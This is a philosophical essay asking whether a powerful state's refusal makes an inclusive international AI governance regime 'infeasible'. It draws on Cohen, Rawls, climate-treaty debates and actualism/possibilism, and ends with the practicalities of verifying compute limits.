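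South could likewise announce that it will never comply with the exclusive regime. If refusing a regime made it infeasible, South's refusal would rule out the exclusive regime just as North's would rule out the inclusive one, and the only alternative left would be no agreement. North might reply that it could force South to comply whereas South could not force North, which may well be true but shows only that North is stronger.

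### When every state must gain

Lawyers and philosophers have had a similar dispute about climate treaties. Posner and Weisbach (2013), in *International Paretianism*, defend the principle that a climate treaty should advance the interests of every state that joins it. They want negotiators to stop using climate treaties to right past wrongs or redistribute wealth, and to develop a feasible treaty that states will join because they expect to gain.

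The philosopher Simon Caney objected that governments often refuse a fair but burdensome treaty because their voters would punish them for complying. In his view, the voters then have a duty not to punish them. Posner answers in *Response to Simon Caney on feasibility and climate change justice* that voters don't recognise any such duty, so governments would still expect to be punished for complying.

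Posner is probably right about what most voters will do. But a foreign negotiator who says that American voters won't accept a treaty is reporting a fact about other people, whereas voters who say so are reporting their own decision. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in slides on the dangers of economic realism, calls this "being your own feasibility constraint". He also quotes a 2007 article in which Posner and Cass Sunstein say that other nations can secure China's cooperation only with a special inducement, such as cash. They ask whether the United States should also be paid to take part, and find it puzzling that nobody suggests it.

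Even on Posner and Weisbach's principle, North's refusal may not make the inclusive regime infeasible. Suppose the benefits in the example divide as follows. Each state judges the value of its own share, so North's figures already include what its lead is worth to it.

| Arrangement | North | East | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Exclusive regime | 37 | 18 | 5 | 60 |
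| Inclusive regime | 32 | 28 | 25 | 85 |

The inclusive regime satisfies the principle because every state does better under it than with no agreement. North refuses it because the exclusive regime would give North 5 more. Posner compares a treaty with having no treaty, not with the treaty a state would like best. The inclusive regime would fail his test only if it were worth less than 12 to North, which would mean North put a very high value on staying ahead.

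East and South would gain 30 between them if the inclusive regime replaced the exclusive one. They could pay North 6 to join, and all three would then do better than under the exclusive regime. This might be a sensible deal. Cohen thinks we should sometimes concede incentives to the talented, just as we should sometimes pay a kidnapper, and that it would be reckless to abolish inequalities the poor really depend on. He denies only that the result is just, and says an incentive scheme may be "the best injustice we can get" when powerful people will block anything fairer.

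### Rights to refuse

An obvious objection to the comparison is that kidnapping is wrong to begin with, whereas a state may be entitled to stay out of a treaty. Cohen anticipates this objection. He claims only that if rich people's choice to work less is defensible, something other than the incentive argument must justify it, and not that they are as bad as kidnappers. He calls the incentive argument "naked" when people offer it without any claim about what the rich deserve or are entitled to. Someone who thinks that talented people own their labour and may sell it on whatever terms they like can give the poor listener an answer. Cohen rejects this answer, but he doesn't say that it fails the interpersonal test.

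North can say that it paid for its chips and that sovereign states decide for themselves which treaties to sign. This is a serious answer, but North would be claiming that it is entitled to refuse while conceding that joining is feasible.

A right to stay out does not show that North is using the right well, since people can act badly within their rights. The right also covers only North's own conduct, while the exclusive regime restricts South as well. If sovereignty allows each state to decide for itself about frontier AI, it allows South to decide too. North would need a further reason why the regime should preserve its own right to decide but not South's.

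Defenders of Rawls have a different reply to Cohen, which doesn't rely on absolute ownership. Lloyd (2025), in *Reciprocity, Self-interest, and Citizen Virtue in Justice as Fairness*, describes Zelda, a nightclub singer. The waiters get bigger tips when she sings, so they would benefit if she took more shifts. Zelda does her church's books for free, and she will sing more only if she earns enough to pay a bookkeeper to do them instead. Lloyd denies that this is anything like extortion, because people may legitimately pursue their own plans unless their ends or means are impermissible.

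Lloyd also thinks Cohen misread the difference principle. Rawls described it as a principle of mutual benefit, so an arrangement that covered Zelda's costs but left her no better off would not satisfy it. And individuals can't keep a whole society fair by being conscientious about their own pay, since nobody can trace the long-run effects of so many transactions. Rawls gives the job of keeping society fair to its basic institutions, within which citizens are free to pursue their own aims.

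This reply has considerable force against what Cohen asks of individuals. He thinks a doctor who could earn £40,000 in a hospital post, but strictly needs only £15,000 to do the job or to make up for its burdens, should offer to work for £15,000 if she is wholeheartedly committed to the difference principle. It is easy to sympathise with a doctor who would rather take the £40,000, pay her taxes and keep the rest.

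The reply helps North less. Lloyd's citizens live in a just society where everyone's basic needs are met and institutions maintain fair background conditions. States have no comparable institutions, and an AI regime would be one of the first. North is using its bargaining power to decide what the rules will be, rather than pursuing its own plans under fair rules. It can also see the effects of its choice far better than a singer or a doctor can, because the outcome is 60 or 85 depending on whether it signs. Unlike North, Zelda doesn't forbid others to do the work she declines, since the waiters may still sing when she turns down an extra shift.

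Mutual benefit doesn't favour North either, since the inclusive regime would give it 20 more than it would get without an agreement. Lloyd's argument would better suit a state that kept its chips, stayed out of the treaty and left other states alone.

Samuel Scheffler, who commented on the lectures, raised another objection. He suggested that incentives may draw out effort that people can't summon at will, as when a runner needs a rival to reach her best time. Cohen conceded that he had not ruled this out. North could similarly say that its researchers do their best work when they are trying to stay ahead. If so, the estimate of 85 is too high, because research would slow under equal rules. But this would be a reason to correct the estimate, and North would have to show by how much.

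### Whether states owe one another reasons

Cohen's test presupposes what he calls a justificatory community, a group whose members accept that others may ask them to justify conduct on which a policy depends. An argument that fails the test treats the people it mentions as outside that community. Cohen does not try to settle who ought to belong to it. Rawls doubted that a society of states had enough cohesion to support the difference principle.

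One of Cohen's examples seems to favour North. When Harold Wilson was prime minister, British ministers defended some economic policies by saying that the "gnomes of Zurich", the international bankers, would punish the country if it did anything else. The bankers were foreigners, so it would not have seemed appropriate for the British government to ask them to justify themselves. North could likewise ask South to treat it as a powerful outsider whose behaviour South has to plan for. But Cohen mentions that some people think all human beings should form one community. They would regard it as a defect if an argument that rich countries put to poor ones failed when made face to face.

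We don't have to decide how far community extends, because under the exclusive regime North and East would claim a right to make rules for South. The bankers could make a policy expensive for Britain, but they claimed no such right. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish accepting an institution as legitimate from complying out of self-interest or because of coercion. On their account, judgements of legitimacy appeal to people's capacity to be moved by moral reasons. They also hold that those who run an institution must publicly justify at least its more controversial and consequential policies.

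If North wants South to regard the rules as binding, it has to offer South reasons. It could avoid this by giving up its claim to legitimacy and relying on its bargaining power. South would then have a reason to comply when complying benefited it or when disobeying was too dangerous, but no reason to think that North had a right to its compliance.

Holbo worries more generally that Cohen sets the standard of common justification too high for any real society, because some people will reject Cohen's principles, just as some will reject Rawls's. The objection would be decisive if the test required everyone's agreement, but it requires only that the speaker have a satisfactory answer, which listeners may still dislike.

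### Good and bad reasons for refusing

Whether North has a satisfactory answer depends on why it refuses. The simplest reason is self-interest. Cohen accepts Scheffler's view that people may give their own interests some extra weight, even when others would be better off if they didn't. Many people would allow governments more extra weight than they would allow individuals, because governments act on behalf of their citizens.

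In the example, joining would leave North 5 worse off than under the exclusive regime, while East and South would together gain 30. If North may give its own losses three times the weight of other states' gains, its loss counts as 15 and it should still join. Self-interest would justify refusing only if North could give its losses more than six times the weight of the others' gains. Cohen makes a similar point about Britain, doubting that a modest right to favour oneself could justify the existing contrast between luxury and want.

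North might say that South would behave the same way if it had the chips. Perhaps it would, but an act isn't justified just because most people in the same position would do it. Cohen points out that a slave need not be impressed when a master says that the slave would have kept slaves too if born into a slaveholding family.

Self-interest is a better reason when joining would impose a special burden. Cohen has no objection to high pay for overworked surgeons who would otherwise lead miserable lives, since the money only compensates them for the burden of the work. Suppose North has a hostile neighbour outside the talks and giving up its lead would expose it to attack. It might then end up worse off than East and South under the inclusive regime, and could reasonably ask for compensation, such as a security guarantee. But this would be a request for better terms within an inclusive regime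 and wouldn't justify an exclusive one.

North may also refuse out of distrust, believing that East would cheat and that inspectors couldn't detect it in time. In that case North's preferences are not the only obstacle, and if the evidence supports its fear, it has a good answer when South asks why it won't join. North should be able to say what would change its mind, such as an inspection method that passed certain trials. It should also let others examine the evidence, as far as it can without revealing secrets an opponent could exploit.

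North's distrust should also be consistent. The exclusive regime would need inspectors to confirm that South was training no frontier systems, and probably to check on East as well. If North trusts inspection enough to enforce restrictions on others, it can't plausibly say that inspection is too unreliable for equal rules. It could still argue that a total ban is easier to verify than limits on training, because under a ban any large cluster of chips would be suspicious. South could ask its own engineers to check this technical claim.

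Distrust can also be mutual, as when North and East each keep their data centres closed because they expect the other to do the same. Each government can then truthfully cite the other's behaviour, but like the generals and the Lithuanians, each helps to make the other's premise true. Cohen says that if they accept that they owe each other reasons, each will try to show that the other's premise ought to be false, whether or not it is true.

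A government may also refuse because it thinks the proposal is morally wrong. Suppose the inclusive regime would allow a fourth state, which imprisons its critics without trial, to develop systems for mass surveillance. North could refuse to take part even if joining would make it richer. It would have the same objection if every government, including North, were willing to sign, so it would not be citing its own refusal as a fixed fact. If the objection is sound, the proposal fails Buchanan and Keohane's condition of minimal moral acceptability and is excluded from the comparison for that reason.

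North would have to state its objection openly, so that others could answer it or amend the proposal. A rule against surveillance systems might remove the problem and leave the rest of the regime intact. If North still refused after that amendment, surveillance was probably not its main reason.

South can also have moral reasons to refuse. Cohen argues that it isn't necessarily irrational for poor people to vote for higher taxes on the rich even if they expect to lose by it, because they may care more about not cooperating with an unfair use of power. In the example, South would get 2 instead of 5 if it rejected the exclusive regime, and it might decide that its self-respect was worth the loss. But if the regime collapsed without South, North would lose 25 and East 12, so South would owe them an explanation too. It has a better explanation than North does, because it could say that it was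 willing to join on equal terms.

### States that tie their own hands

In all these cases North could join if it decided to. But a state can also make a choice that later leaves it unable to join. Suppose that shortly before the talks, North fills its data centres with chips that lack the monitoring hardware an inclusive regime would need, and replacing them would take three years. Its negotiator is then telling the truth when she says that North can't join next spring.

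A kidnapper who had locked the child in a vault with a timer set for Friday could truthfully say on Wednesday that he couldn't return her that day. The parents would have to plan for that, but nobody would accept it as a defence, because he set the timer. We should ask him why he set it, just as we should ask North why it bought those chips.

Cohen observes that the further back we trace how a set of options came about, the more often we find that someone's choice closed off the others. He doesn't accept the rich's habit of expecting high pay as proof that they can't work for less, because the habit comes from living in an unequal society and can change. Nor does he let them rely on a belief that they are entitled to high pay, because the argument for inequality is supposed to work without appealing to entitlement.

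A similar restriction should apply to transition costs that North creates by building its army and industry around an AI lead. Some of these costs would fall on people who had no say in the policy, so they matter when states decide whether to change it. But the officials who created the costs can't present them as a misfortune.

A state may have had good reasons for limiting its own options. Its legislators may have required a large majority for treaties last century without thinking about AI, or North may have promised an ally long ago to keep certain designs secret. Whether the state may cite such a limit depends on why it bound itself, whether it could foresee the effect, and whether it is now doing anything to remove the limit. An old constitutional rule is quite different from one that a legislature adopts the week before a summit to strengthen its negotiator's position. Legal limits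 can also be easier to remove than physical ones, because a legislature may be able to repeal a recent law within a month, but nobody can refit hundreds of thousands of chips that quickly.

In the chip example, the inclusive regime becomes feasible only after three years. North can truthfully cite the missing hardware to explain why an exclusive or partial arrangement should come first, but not to defend a permanent exclusive regime or one that lets North keep buying chips without monitors.

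### Whose consent counts

A defender of North could appeal to consent instead of feasibility, arguing that no international regime is legitimate unless states agree to it. North's refusal would then disqualify the inclusive regime even though North could have joined.

Buchanan and Keohane reject the general principle that an institution needs every state's consent to be legitimate. Many states are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' human rights, which makes those states illegitimate and unable to confer legitimacy by consenting. Requiring every state to agree would also give tyrannies a "legitimacy veto", since a dictator could deprive even the most valuable institution of its right to rule by refusing to sign.

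The best argument for requiring every state's consent is that it protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane think the requirement's drawbacks outweigh this protection. They add that weak states are the majority in multilateral institutions and generally have less to fear from powerful states inside those institutions than outside them. The second point is more doubtful for an exclusive AI regime, whose rules would favour the strong. A weak state might be safer staying out of such a regime if the powerful members would then leave it alone.

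They take the consent of democracies more seriously. They say there is a strong presumption that a global institution is illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. A democratic government has at least some claim to speak for the people who would live under the rules. If most such governments rejected the inclusive regime, its supporters would need a strong case for it.

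But the presumption doesn't give each democracy a veto. Some may choose to stay out, as Switzerland stayed out of the United Nations until 2002. A democracy may also be the state that an institution needs to restrain. Buchanan and Keohane say that the opposition of a democracy fighting an unjust war would hardly delegitimize an institution for preventing such wars. Likewise, an AI regime meant to stop reckless training runs would not become illegitimate just because the most reckless developer was a democracy and voted against it.

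Democratic approval at home is also a poor justification to offer people abroad. Buchanan and Keohane warn that democracies tend to disregard the legitimate interests of foreigners, because governments answer to their own voters. Democracies also tend to be richer than other states, so requiring only their consent could work against the world's poorest people. If North's voters overwhelmingly support keeping the lead, that is good evidence of what they want, but South's citizens had no vote and would bear most of the restrictions.

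South's consent to the exclusive regime would not settle the matter either. Buchanan and Keohane note that weak democracies hardly join the World Trade Organization voluntarily, because they would lose so much by staying out, and that consent normally has to be substantially voluntary to make an institution legitimate. If North has ruled out the inclusive regime, South must choose between 5 and 2. South would sign because it prefers 5, which is very little evidence that North and East have a right to restrict it.

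## Planning around another's refusal

South's government can believe that North could join the inclusive regime and is wrong to stay out, yet still expect it to stay out, and South has to decide what to do in that case. A campaigner in East who wants equal rules and an adviser South has hired for the negotiations are in the same position, because none of them can sign for North. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued about how predictions of bad behaviour should affect what a person ought to do. Their standard example is someone who predicts his own bad behaviour.

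### Professor Procrastinate

In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is the best person to review it and has the time. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review, and only his habit of delay would stop him. But if he accepted, he would never write it, which would be the worst outcome. If he declined, the editor would find a less expert reviewer who would finish the job.

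Actualists judge an act by what would happen if the agent did it, so they think Procrastinate ought to decline. Possibilists judge it by what the agent could go on to do. They think he ought to accept, because accepting belongs to the best series of acts open to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the two sides may agree completely about what Procrastinate can do. They disagree about whether the fact that he would not write the review affects his obligations.

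In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Yishai Cohen and Travis Timmerman assign values to the outcomes of a similar case. Alice's former partner has invited her to his wedding. Going and staying sober is worth 20, staying at home to work on a paper is worth 15, and going and getting drunk is worth −20. Alice would get drunk if she went. A possibilist tells her to accept because she could achieve 20. An actualist tells her to decline because accepting would lead to −20.

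Possibilism seems to give Alice dangerous advice, since she would ruin the wedding if she went but didn't stay sober. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional obligation to go and stay sober, but that she ought to decline given that she would get drunk.

Actualism is harder to defend when people are predicted to behave much worse than they could. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today. It also seems to let people escape an obligation simply by being disposed to behave badly.

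Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, think that Procrastinate ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and write. He can't do both. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they argue that he can still do everything he ought to. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, he would have had no obligation to decline.

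Timmerman describes a hybrid view with two kinds of "ought", moral and practical. An agent's failings don't affect what she morally ought to do, but they do affect what she practically ought to do, which may be to do something wrong now to prevent herself from doing something worse later.

### When someone else will fail

South can't falsify the prediction about North the way Procrastinate can falsify the one about himself. Even if South signed the inclusive treaty and kept every rule, North would still stay out. North's signature is not one of South's possible acts, so a possibilist also has to treat it as part of South's circumstances. In *Non-ideal accessibility*, Lawford-Smith (2012) regards it as uncontroversial that if I can do something only if you act first, and you won't, I have no obligation to do it.

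North has no excuse under actualism either. An actualist asks what would happen if North signed, and if North would then keep the rules, signing leads to the best result. North's present unwillingness to sign is irrelevant to that question. Actualists and possibilists would advise North differently only if it would cheat after signing. For example, if North would let East and South open their data centres and then secretly resume unrestricted training, an actualist might tell it not to sign, while a possibilist would tell it to sign and comply.

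South can face the same problem about its own future conduct. It might accept the exclusive regime for ten years, planning to use that time to build support for equal rules. If its ministers know that later governments would abandon the effort, a possibilist could still recommend the ten-year treaty. An actualist would seek one that expired after three years, so that South had to revisit the issue.

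Lawford-Smith thinks it odd that other people are allowed to use predictions about us that we aren't allowed to use ourselves. She gives Professor Procrastinate an assistant, Adam, who knows that the professor has never finished a review. Adam can sensibly decline an invitation to review on his behalf, but if the professor declined for the same reason, philosophers would accuse him of making excuses. She proposes that both should be able to rely on the evidence, at least when the professor has repeatedly tried and failed.

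She does not extend this to cases where an agent simply decides not to act. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, China and the United States decided not to cooperate in cutting emissions. Her account implies that they still ought to cooperate, but it does not cover what they ought to do instead. She would like to add that, since they won't cooperate, they should at least not claim other countries' cuts as credits, but she admits that her account would need something extra to allow this.

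Estlund (2014), in *Utopophobia*, allows for such fallback duties by separating aspirational theory from concessive theory. An aspirational theory sets out what people ought to do, however unlikely they are to do it. A concessive theory sets out what should happen given that they won't do it, but their original duty remains. North ought to join the inclusive regime. If it won't, it ought at least not to punish East and South for adopting equal rules between themselves.

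Estlund uses an example to illustrate the difference between what North can do and what South can get North to do. A school requires a teenager to arrive on time. He could, but he spends so long in front of the mirror that he is often late, whatever his parents try. The requirement is still possible to meet, because it applies to the son and not to his parents.

### What an adviser should recommend

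A friend who knew Procrastinate's record would probably advise him to decline. Some actualists take this as evidence that he ought to decline. Possibilists answer that giving advice is an act with its own consequences, so the best advice may be false. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what we say. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should tell him to turn left, though he ought to turn right.

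An adviser could reasonably urge North to sign the exclusive treaty without believing that this is what North ought to do. If North will never accept equal rules, persuading it to accept some rules may be the best she can do. She would misuse her advice if she later cited it as proof that North had met its obligations.

In *Feasibility in Optimizing Ethics*, Brennan (2014) proposes that we assess actions the person being advised controls, rather than more distant goals. "Create an inclusive regime" is poor advice for South because South can't do it. But South can announce that it supports equal rules, pay for trials of inspection methods, or refuse a treaty with no end date. North's adviser can recommend joining, since North controls whether it joins.

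Brennan also notes that people can often keep something they could not have brought about, as a lottery winner can usually keep the prize. If a sympathetic government in North unexpectedly joined the inclusive regime, East and South might be able to help keep it going. They would have a better chance if they had prepared for this.

### The example with realistic chances of an attempt

When we assumed that the states would attempt whichever regime we were considering, the inclusive attempt was worth 65.5 and the exclusive attempt 56. South's adviser can't assume this. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that the states will attempt the exclusive regime if South pursues it, but only a 0.05 chance that they will attempt the inclusive regime if South pursues that instead. If they make no attempt, everyone together gets 20, as with no agreement.

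- Exclusive regime: 0.8 × 56 + 0.2 × 20 = 48.8
- Inclusive regime: 0.05 × 65.5 + 0.95 × 20 ≈ 22.3

The ranking has reversed, although the benefits of each regime and its chance of success once attempted are unchanged. If South can pursue only one regime and wants the greatest total benefit, it should pursue the exclusive one. Let *p* be the chance that the states would attempt the inclusive regime. Pursuing only the inclusive regime would instead be better if 65.5*p* + 20(1 − *p*) is greater than 48.8, which requires *p* to be above 28.8/45.5, or about 63 per cent.

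South might care more about its own people than about the total, so we can repeat the calculation with each state's share from the earlier example. There, South gets 2 with no agreement, 5 under the exclusive regime and 25 under the inclusive one.

| Whose benefit counts | Pursuing the exclusive regime | An actual attempt at the inclusive regime | Chance of an attempt needed to prefer pursuing only the inclusive regime |
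|---|---|---|---|
| All three states | 48.8 | 65.5 | 63% |
| North | 30.0 | 26.0 | None is high enough |
| East | 14.6 | 21.4 | 56% |
| South | 4.2 | 18.1 | 13% |

South needs a much lower chance of success to justify holding out for equal rules, because it has little to lose by giving up the exclusive regime. At 5 per cent, it does better by pursuing the exclusive regime. But if a change of government in North raised the chance to 20 per cent, South would gain by holding out, even though this would reduce the expected total for the three states. Its adviser should therefore ask whose benefit the cabinet wants to count before she recommends anything.

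South may also be able to ask for the inclusive regime first and fall back on the exclusive one if North refuses to try it. If asking doesn't affect the second negotiation, the expected total is 0.05 × 65.5 + 0.95 × 48.8, or about 49.6, slightly better than pursuing the exclusive regime from the start. If asking annoyed North, asking would still be worthwhile as long as the chance of an attempt at the exclusive regime stayed above about 0.78. Judged by South's own benefit, that chance could fall as low as 0.53.

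### Why the forecast does not settle legitimacy

The comparison of 48.8 with 22.3 may give South a good reason to negotiate for the exclusive regime. But it doesn't show that the regime satisfies the comparative benefit clause, since the 0.05 figure is low only because North is unwilling.

Suppose North were willing enough that the chance of an attempt at the inclusive regime was 0.9. Pursuing that regime would then be worth about 61, well above 48.8. If these expected values determined legitimacy, North could strengthen the exclusive regime's claim to rule merely by becoming more stubborn. Like the kidnapper, North would be rewarded for making its own premise true.

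The forecast still affects how South should treat the exclusive regime. South may have good reason to cooperate with it, and even to help with inspections, because wrecking it would probably lead to no agreement. But this reason depends on North's continued refusal, and North's next government might be easier to persuade, so it supports accepting the regime for a limited period more than committing to it permanently.

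### Climate treaties that every state must like

The condition that every state must judge that it gains from a climate treaty comes from Posner and Weisbach's *Climate Change Justice* (2010). Bernstein (2015) describes it as their pragmatic constraint, which they combined with an economic requirement that the treaty be globally optimal. Under this constraint, if a fair treaty would cost a rich state more than it gained, negotiators should offer that state different terms, and poorer countries with more to fear from climate change might have to make some of the payments.

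Lefkowitz (2023), in *Political Feasibility and a Global Climate Treaty*, defends the condition as a principle of instrumental rationality. People who want a treaty have to choose effective means, and states show very little altruism towards foreigners. This defence is reasonable if the advice is for a negotiator who cannot change what the states want. It doesn't show that the states themselves cannot accept a fairer treaty.

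In *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change*, Budolfson (2021) argues that the realist case fails even if states are entirely self-interested, because a state's interests depend partly on what other states do. Countries with a carbon tax could put tariffs on goods from countries without one, which might make adopting the tax cheaper than refusing it. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and William Nordhaus have proposed arrangements of this kind.

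The same applies to North, which would get 5 more from the exclusive regime than from the inclusive one. If East could reduce North's payoff by 6 for as long as North refused equal rules, North would do better by joining the inclusive regime. East would need enough economic power to do this and would have to consider whether North would retaliate. But an adviser's analysis would be incomplete if it recorded North's preference without considering whether East could change North's choice.

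Budolfson also questions the economics of having poor countries pay rich ones. In Nordhaus's model, until nearly 2100, the best climate policy with a single worldwide carbon tax leaves every region with lower output than it would have with no policy. Payments between countries during that period can't make all of them better off, because there is no overall gain to share. The gains come later, when the policy has prevented greater damage.

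People today could perhaps take compensation from their richer descendants, for example by leaving them less capital. But then almost every rich country could compensate its present citizens out of its own future gains, so poor countries would not need to pay. Whether or not this is possible, Posner and Weisbach's condition gives little support to payments from poor countries to rich ones.

Payments also give states a reason to refuse good offers. Budolfson points out that if a treaty needs one large state, that state may hope for a bigger payment and turn down one that would leave it better off. North might refuse the 6 that would make joining worthwhile and hold out for 29 of the 30 that East and South stand to gain. Its refusal would then be a poor guide to what it would finally accept.

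Gardiner and Weisbach take opposing sides in *Debating Climate Ethics*. Gardiner thinks a policy based on narrow economic self-interest may lead to endorsing "climate extortion", in which countries that cause the damage demand payment from its victims. He also treats self-interest as less fixed than the realists assume. In his slides, he contrasts narrow with expansive self-interest and asks whether self-interest might cover three generations. A government that counted its citizens' grandchildren could judge the same treaty differently without becoming more generous to foreigners.

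Bernstein (2016) denies that the condition requires excluding justice. She argues that Posner and Weisbach's objections to distributive principles do not rule out the principles of Rawls's *The Law of Peoples*, which include obligations to secure basic human rights for everyone. If she is right, negotiators could still reject treaties that left people without the means to live, even if they gave up on sharing all the costs fairly.

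Lefkowitz considers the further objection that poor states will reject a treaty that makes them pay rich ones, because it ignores or worsens the injustice they already suffer. If rich states' reluctance limits which treaties are feasible, so does poor states' reluctance, and there may be no treaty that everyone would accept. Negotiators have to find out which objections are easier to overcome, instead of assuming that only powerful states won't change their position.

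### Whether the global order harms the poor

In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), the philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries harm the poor, rather than merely failing to help them, by imposing a global order that foreseeably produces severe poverty, if a feasible alternative would avoid that poverty. Because Pogge compares the present order with what could replace it, people in a poor country can be harmed even if they are better off than their grandparents were.

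Pogge's examples include the rules on who may sell a country's resources and borrow in its name. Other governments let whoever holds power do both, even a general who has just seized it. This makes coups more profitable and helps dictators stay in office. Pogge thinks governments could change these rules. He also proposes a Global Resources Dividend, under which states would pay a fund for the poor a small share of the value of the natural resources they use or sell. He estimated that about 1 per cent of the world's annual product would be enough.

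In *How Does the Global Order Harm the Poor?* (2005), Mathias Risse doubts that we can establish the comparison Pogge needs. Life expectancy and incomes have risen enormously over the past two centuries, and Risse credits the global order with some of this progress. He also thinks a country's prosperity depends mainly on its own institutions, which outsiders often can't build for it.

Joshua Cohen, in *Philosophy, Social Science, Global Poverty* (2010), accepts that better global rules might reduce poverty, but he finds the evidence too weak to show that minor changes to the rules would eliminate most of it. Pogge can reply that global rules influence domestic institutions, as the sale of oil by dictators shows. That reply makes some improvement plausible, but the strength of the charge of harm depends on how much poverty would remain, which the reply doesn't establish.

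Other doubts are about how to get from the present order to a better one. The philosopher Gillian Brock tried to answer them with examples of progress, including a tax on air tickets that pays for medicines in poor countries. Thirteen governments first agreed to the tax, and 38 eventually adopted it. Lawford-Smith (2011), in *Cosmopolitan Global Justice*, replies that partial success may be poor evidence that full success is possible. Several members of the European Union have carbon taxes, for instance, but the Union has a governing body that the wider world lacks.

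She adds that a plan made of easy steps can still be likely to fail. If three independent steps each have a 0.8 chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8³, or about 0.51. This matters to a charity choosing between campaigning for a new global tax and supplying mosquito nets.

A reform's low chance of adoption is weaker evidence about whether rich governments are harming the poor. If the dividend would work but those governments won't vote for it, they can't cite their own votes as proof that no alternative exists. Joshua Cohen doubts how much the reform would achieve, so his objection would remain even if they all voted for it. Similarly, disputing the value of 85 for the inclusive AI regime raises a different problem from predicting that North won't join.

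### How a forecast of failure can come true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. He described a sound bank that fails because its depositors expect it to fail and rush to withdraw their money. The claim that an agreement is infeasible can also become true because governments believe it, when they base their decisions on what they expect from one another.

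North refuses equal rules because it expects East and South to accept unequal ones. If it expected its refusal to result in no agreement, it would do better to join the inclusive regime. So when ministers from East and South announce that the inclusive regime is infeasible and that they will settle for the exclusive one, they give North a reason to keep refusing.

They can't escape this just by being more hopeful. East would drop from 18 to 6 if the talks collapsed, so North may doubt that East would hold out. East would gain by pursuing only the inclusive regime if the chance of an attempt at it were above 56 per cent. South would accept worse odds, but North might be able to enforce restrictions on South regardless. A commitment from East would matter more than one from South, because the exclusive regime also depends on East keeping the rules.

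A pessimistic forecast can also discourage preparation. If every ministry believes that nobody will ever accept equal inspections, none will fund the trials that might answer North's objections. A few years later, officials can cite the lack of tested methods as further evidence that they were right. By then the technical obstacle is real, but it remains partly because the ministries didn't fund the trials.

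Suppose instead that trials and public pressure could raise the chance of an attempt at the inclusive regime from 0.05 to 0.3, with the exclusive regime still available as a fallback. The expected total would rise from about 49.6 to 53.8. The effort would therefore be worthwhile if its downsides came to less than 4 on the same scale, even though North would still be more likely to refuse than to join.

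Estlund allows that acting as if people will behave better sometimes improves them, but he insists that even then we should go by the actual probabilities. South should count an improvement in North's attitude only to the extent that it has evidence pressure will produce one.

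## Sorting the alternatives to an exclusive AI regime

In the example of North, East and South, North's unwillingness was the only obstacle to the inclusive regime. Actual proposals for governing AI also face technical and institutional obstacles, and governments tend to call a proposal "not feasible" whichever kind it faces. Five arrangements cover most of the possibilities:

- a chip group, in which the United States and its partners trade advanced chips among themselves and restrict everyone else's access
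- an open group, which any state may join if it accepts the same limits and inspections as the founders, and whose members share the benefits
- a pace agreement, in which the United States and China limit how fast they develop more capable systems
- a UN regime, with binding rules and inspections for all states
- a general halt to frontier development everywhere

The chip group is the exclusive regime we are judging, and the other four are its possible alternatives. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) describes something close to the open group. In its proposal, states that control the chip supply would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of safe AI, and keep chips from states that would undercut the rules.

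No government has fully set up any of the five, though US export controls amount to part of a chip group. In November 2026, the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy was the second-tier H200, and only under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These controls slow Chinese developers but don't forbid them to build anything, so the existing arrangement is a weak version of an exclusive regime.

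### What inspectors could detect

How hard an agreement is to verify depends on what it forbids. Large data centres are difficult to hide. In November 2025 the research group Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the power capacity of big AI sites, based on satellite images and building permits. Governments have better satellites and spies, so two rival states could probably find most of each other's largest sites without cooperating.

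Individual chips are much harder to follow. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders knew so little. If all 140,000 were Nvidia H100s, which can draw 700 watts each, together they could draw about 98 megawatts. That would be conspicuous at a single site, but not if the chips were spread across hundreds of ordinary server rooms.

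A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries' data centres, and the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this in November 2026. Satellite images also can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would have to go inside or attach monitoring devices, and the host would want proof that the devices weren't copying its secrets. Researchers have designed such devices, but no international agreement relies on them yet.

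Some important work needs few chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that turning an existing model into its R1 reasoning model cost about $294,000, very little by industry standards. Developers can also spread training across many sites. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines on three continents. That model was small, but a rule that covers only large buildings would miss this kind of training.

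A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, published in November 2025 tries to deal with this. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so if 16 of them ran at 40 per cent of that speed:

- 16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second
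- 10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

A developer whose cluster was just small enough to escape monitoring would therefore need about five years to reach the banned amount of training. But this protection weakens as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a run of 10²⁴ operations five years from now would achieve what takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations today. The drafters admit that better methods could make the treaty less effective, and would also restrict some research. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect banned research than a banned cluster.

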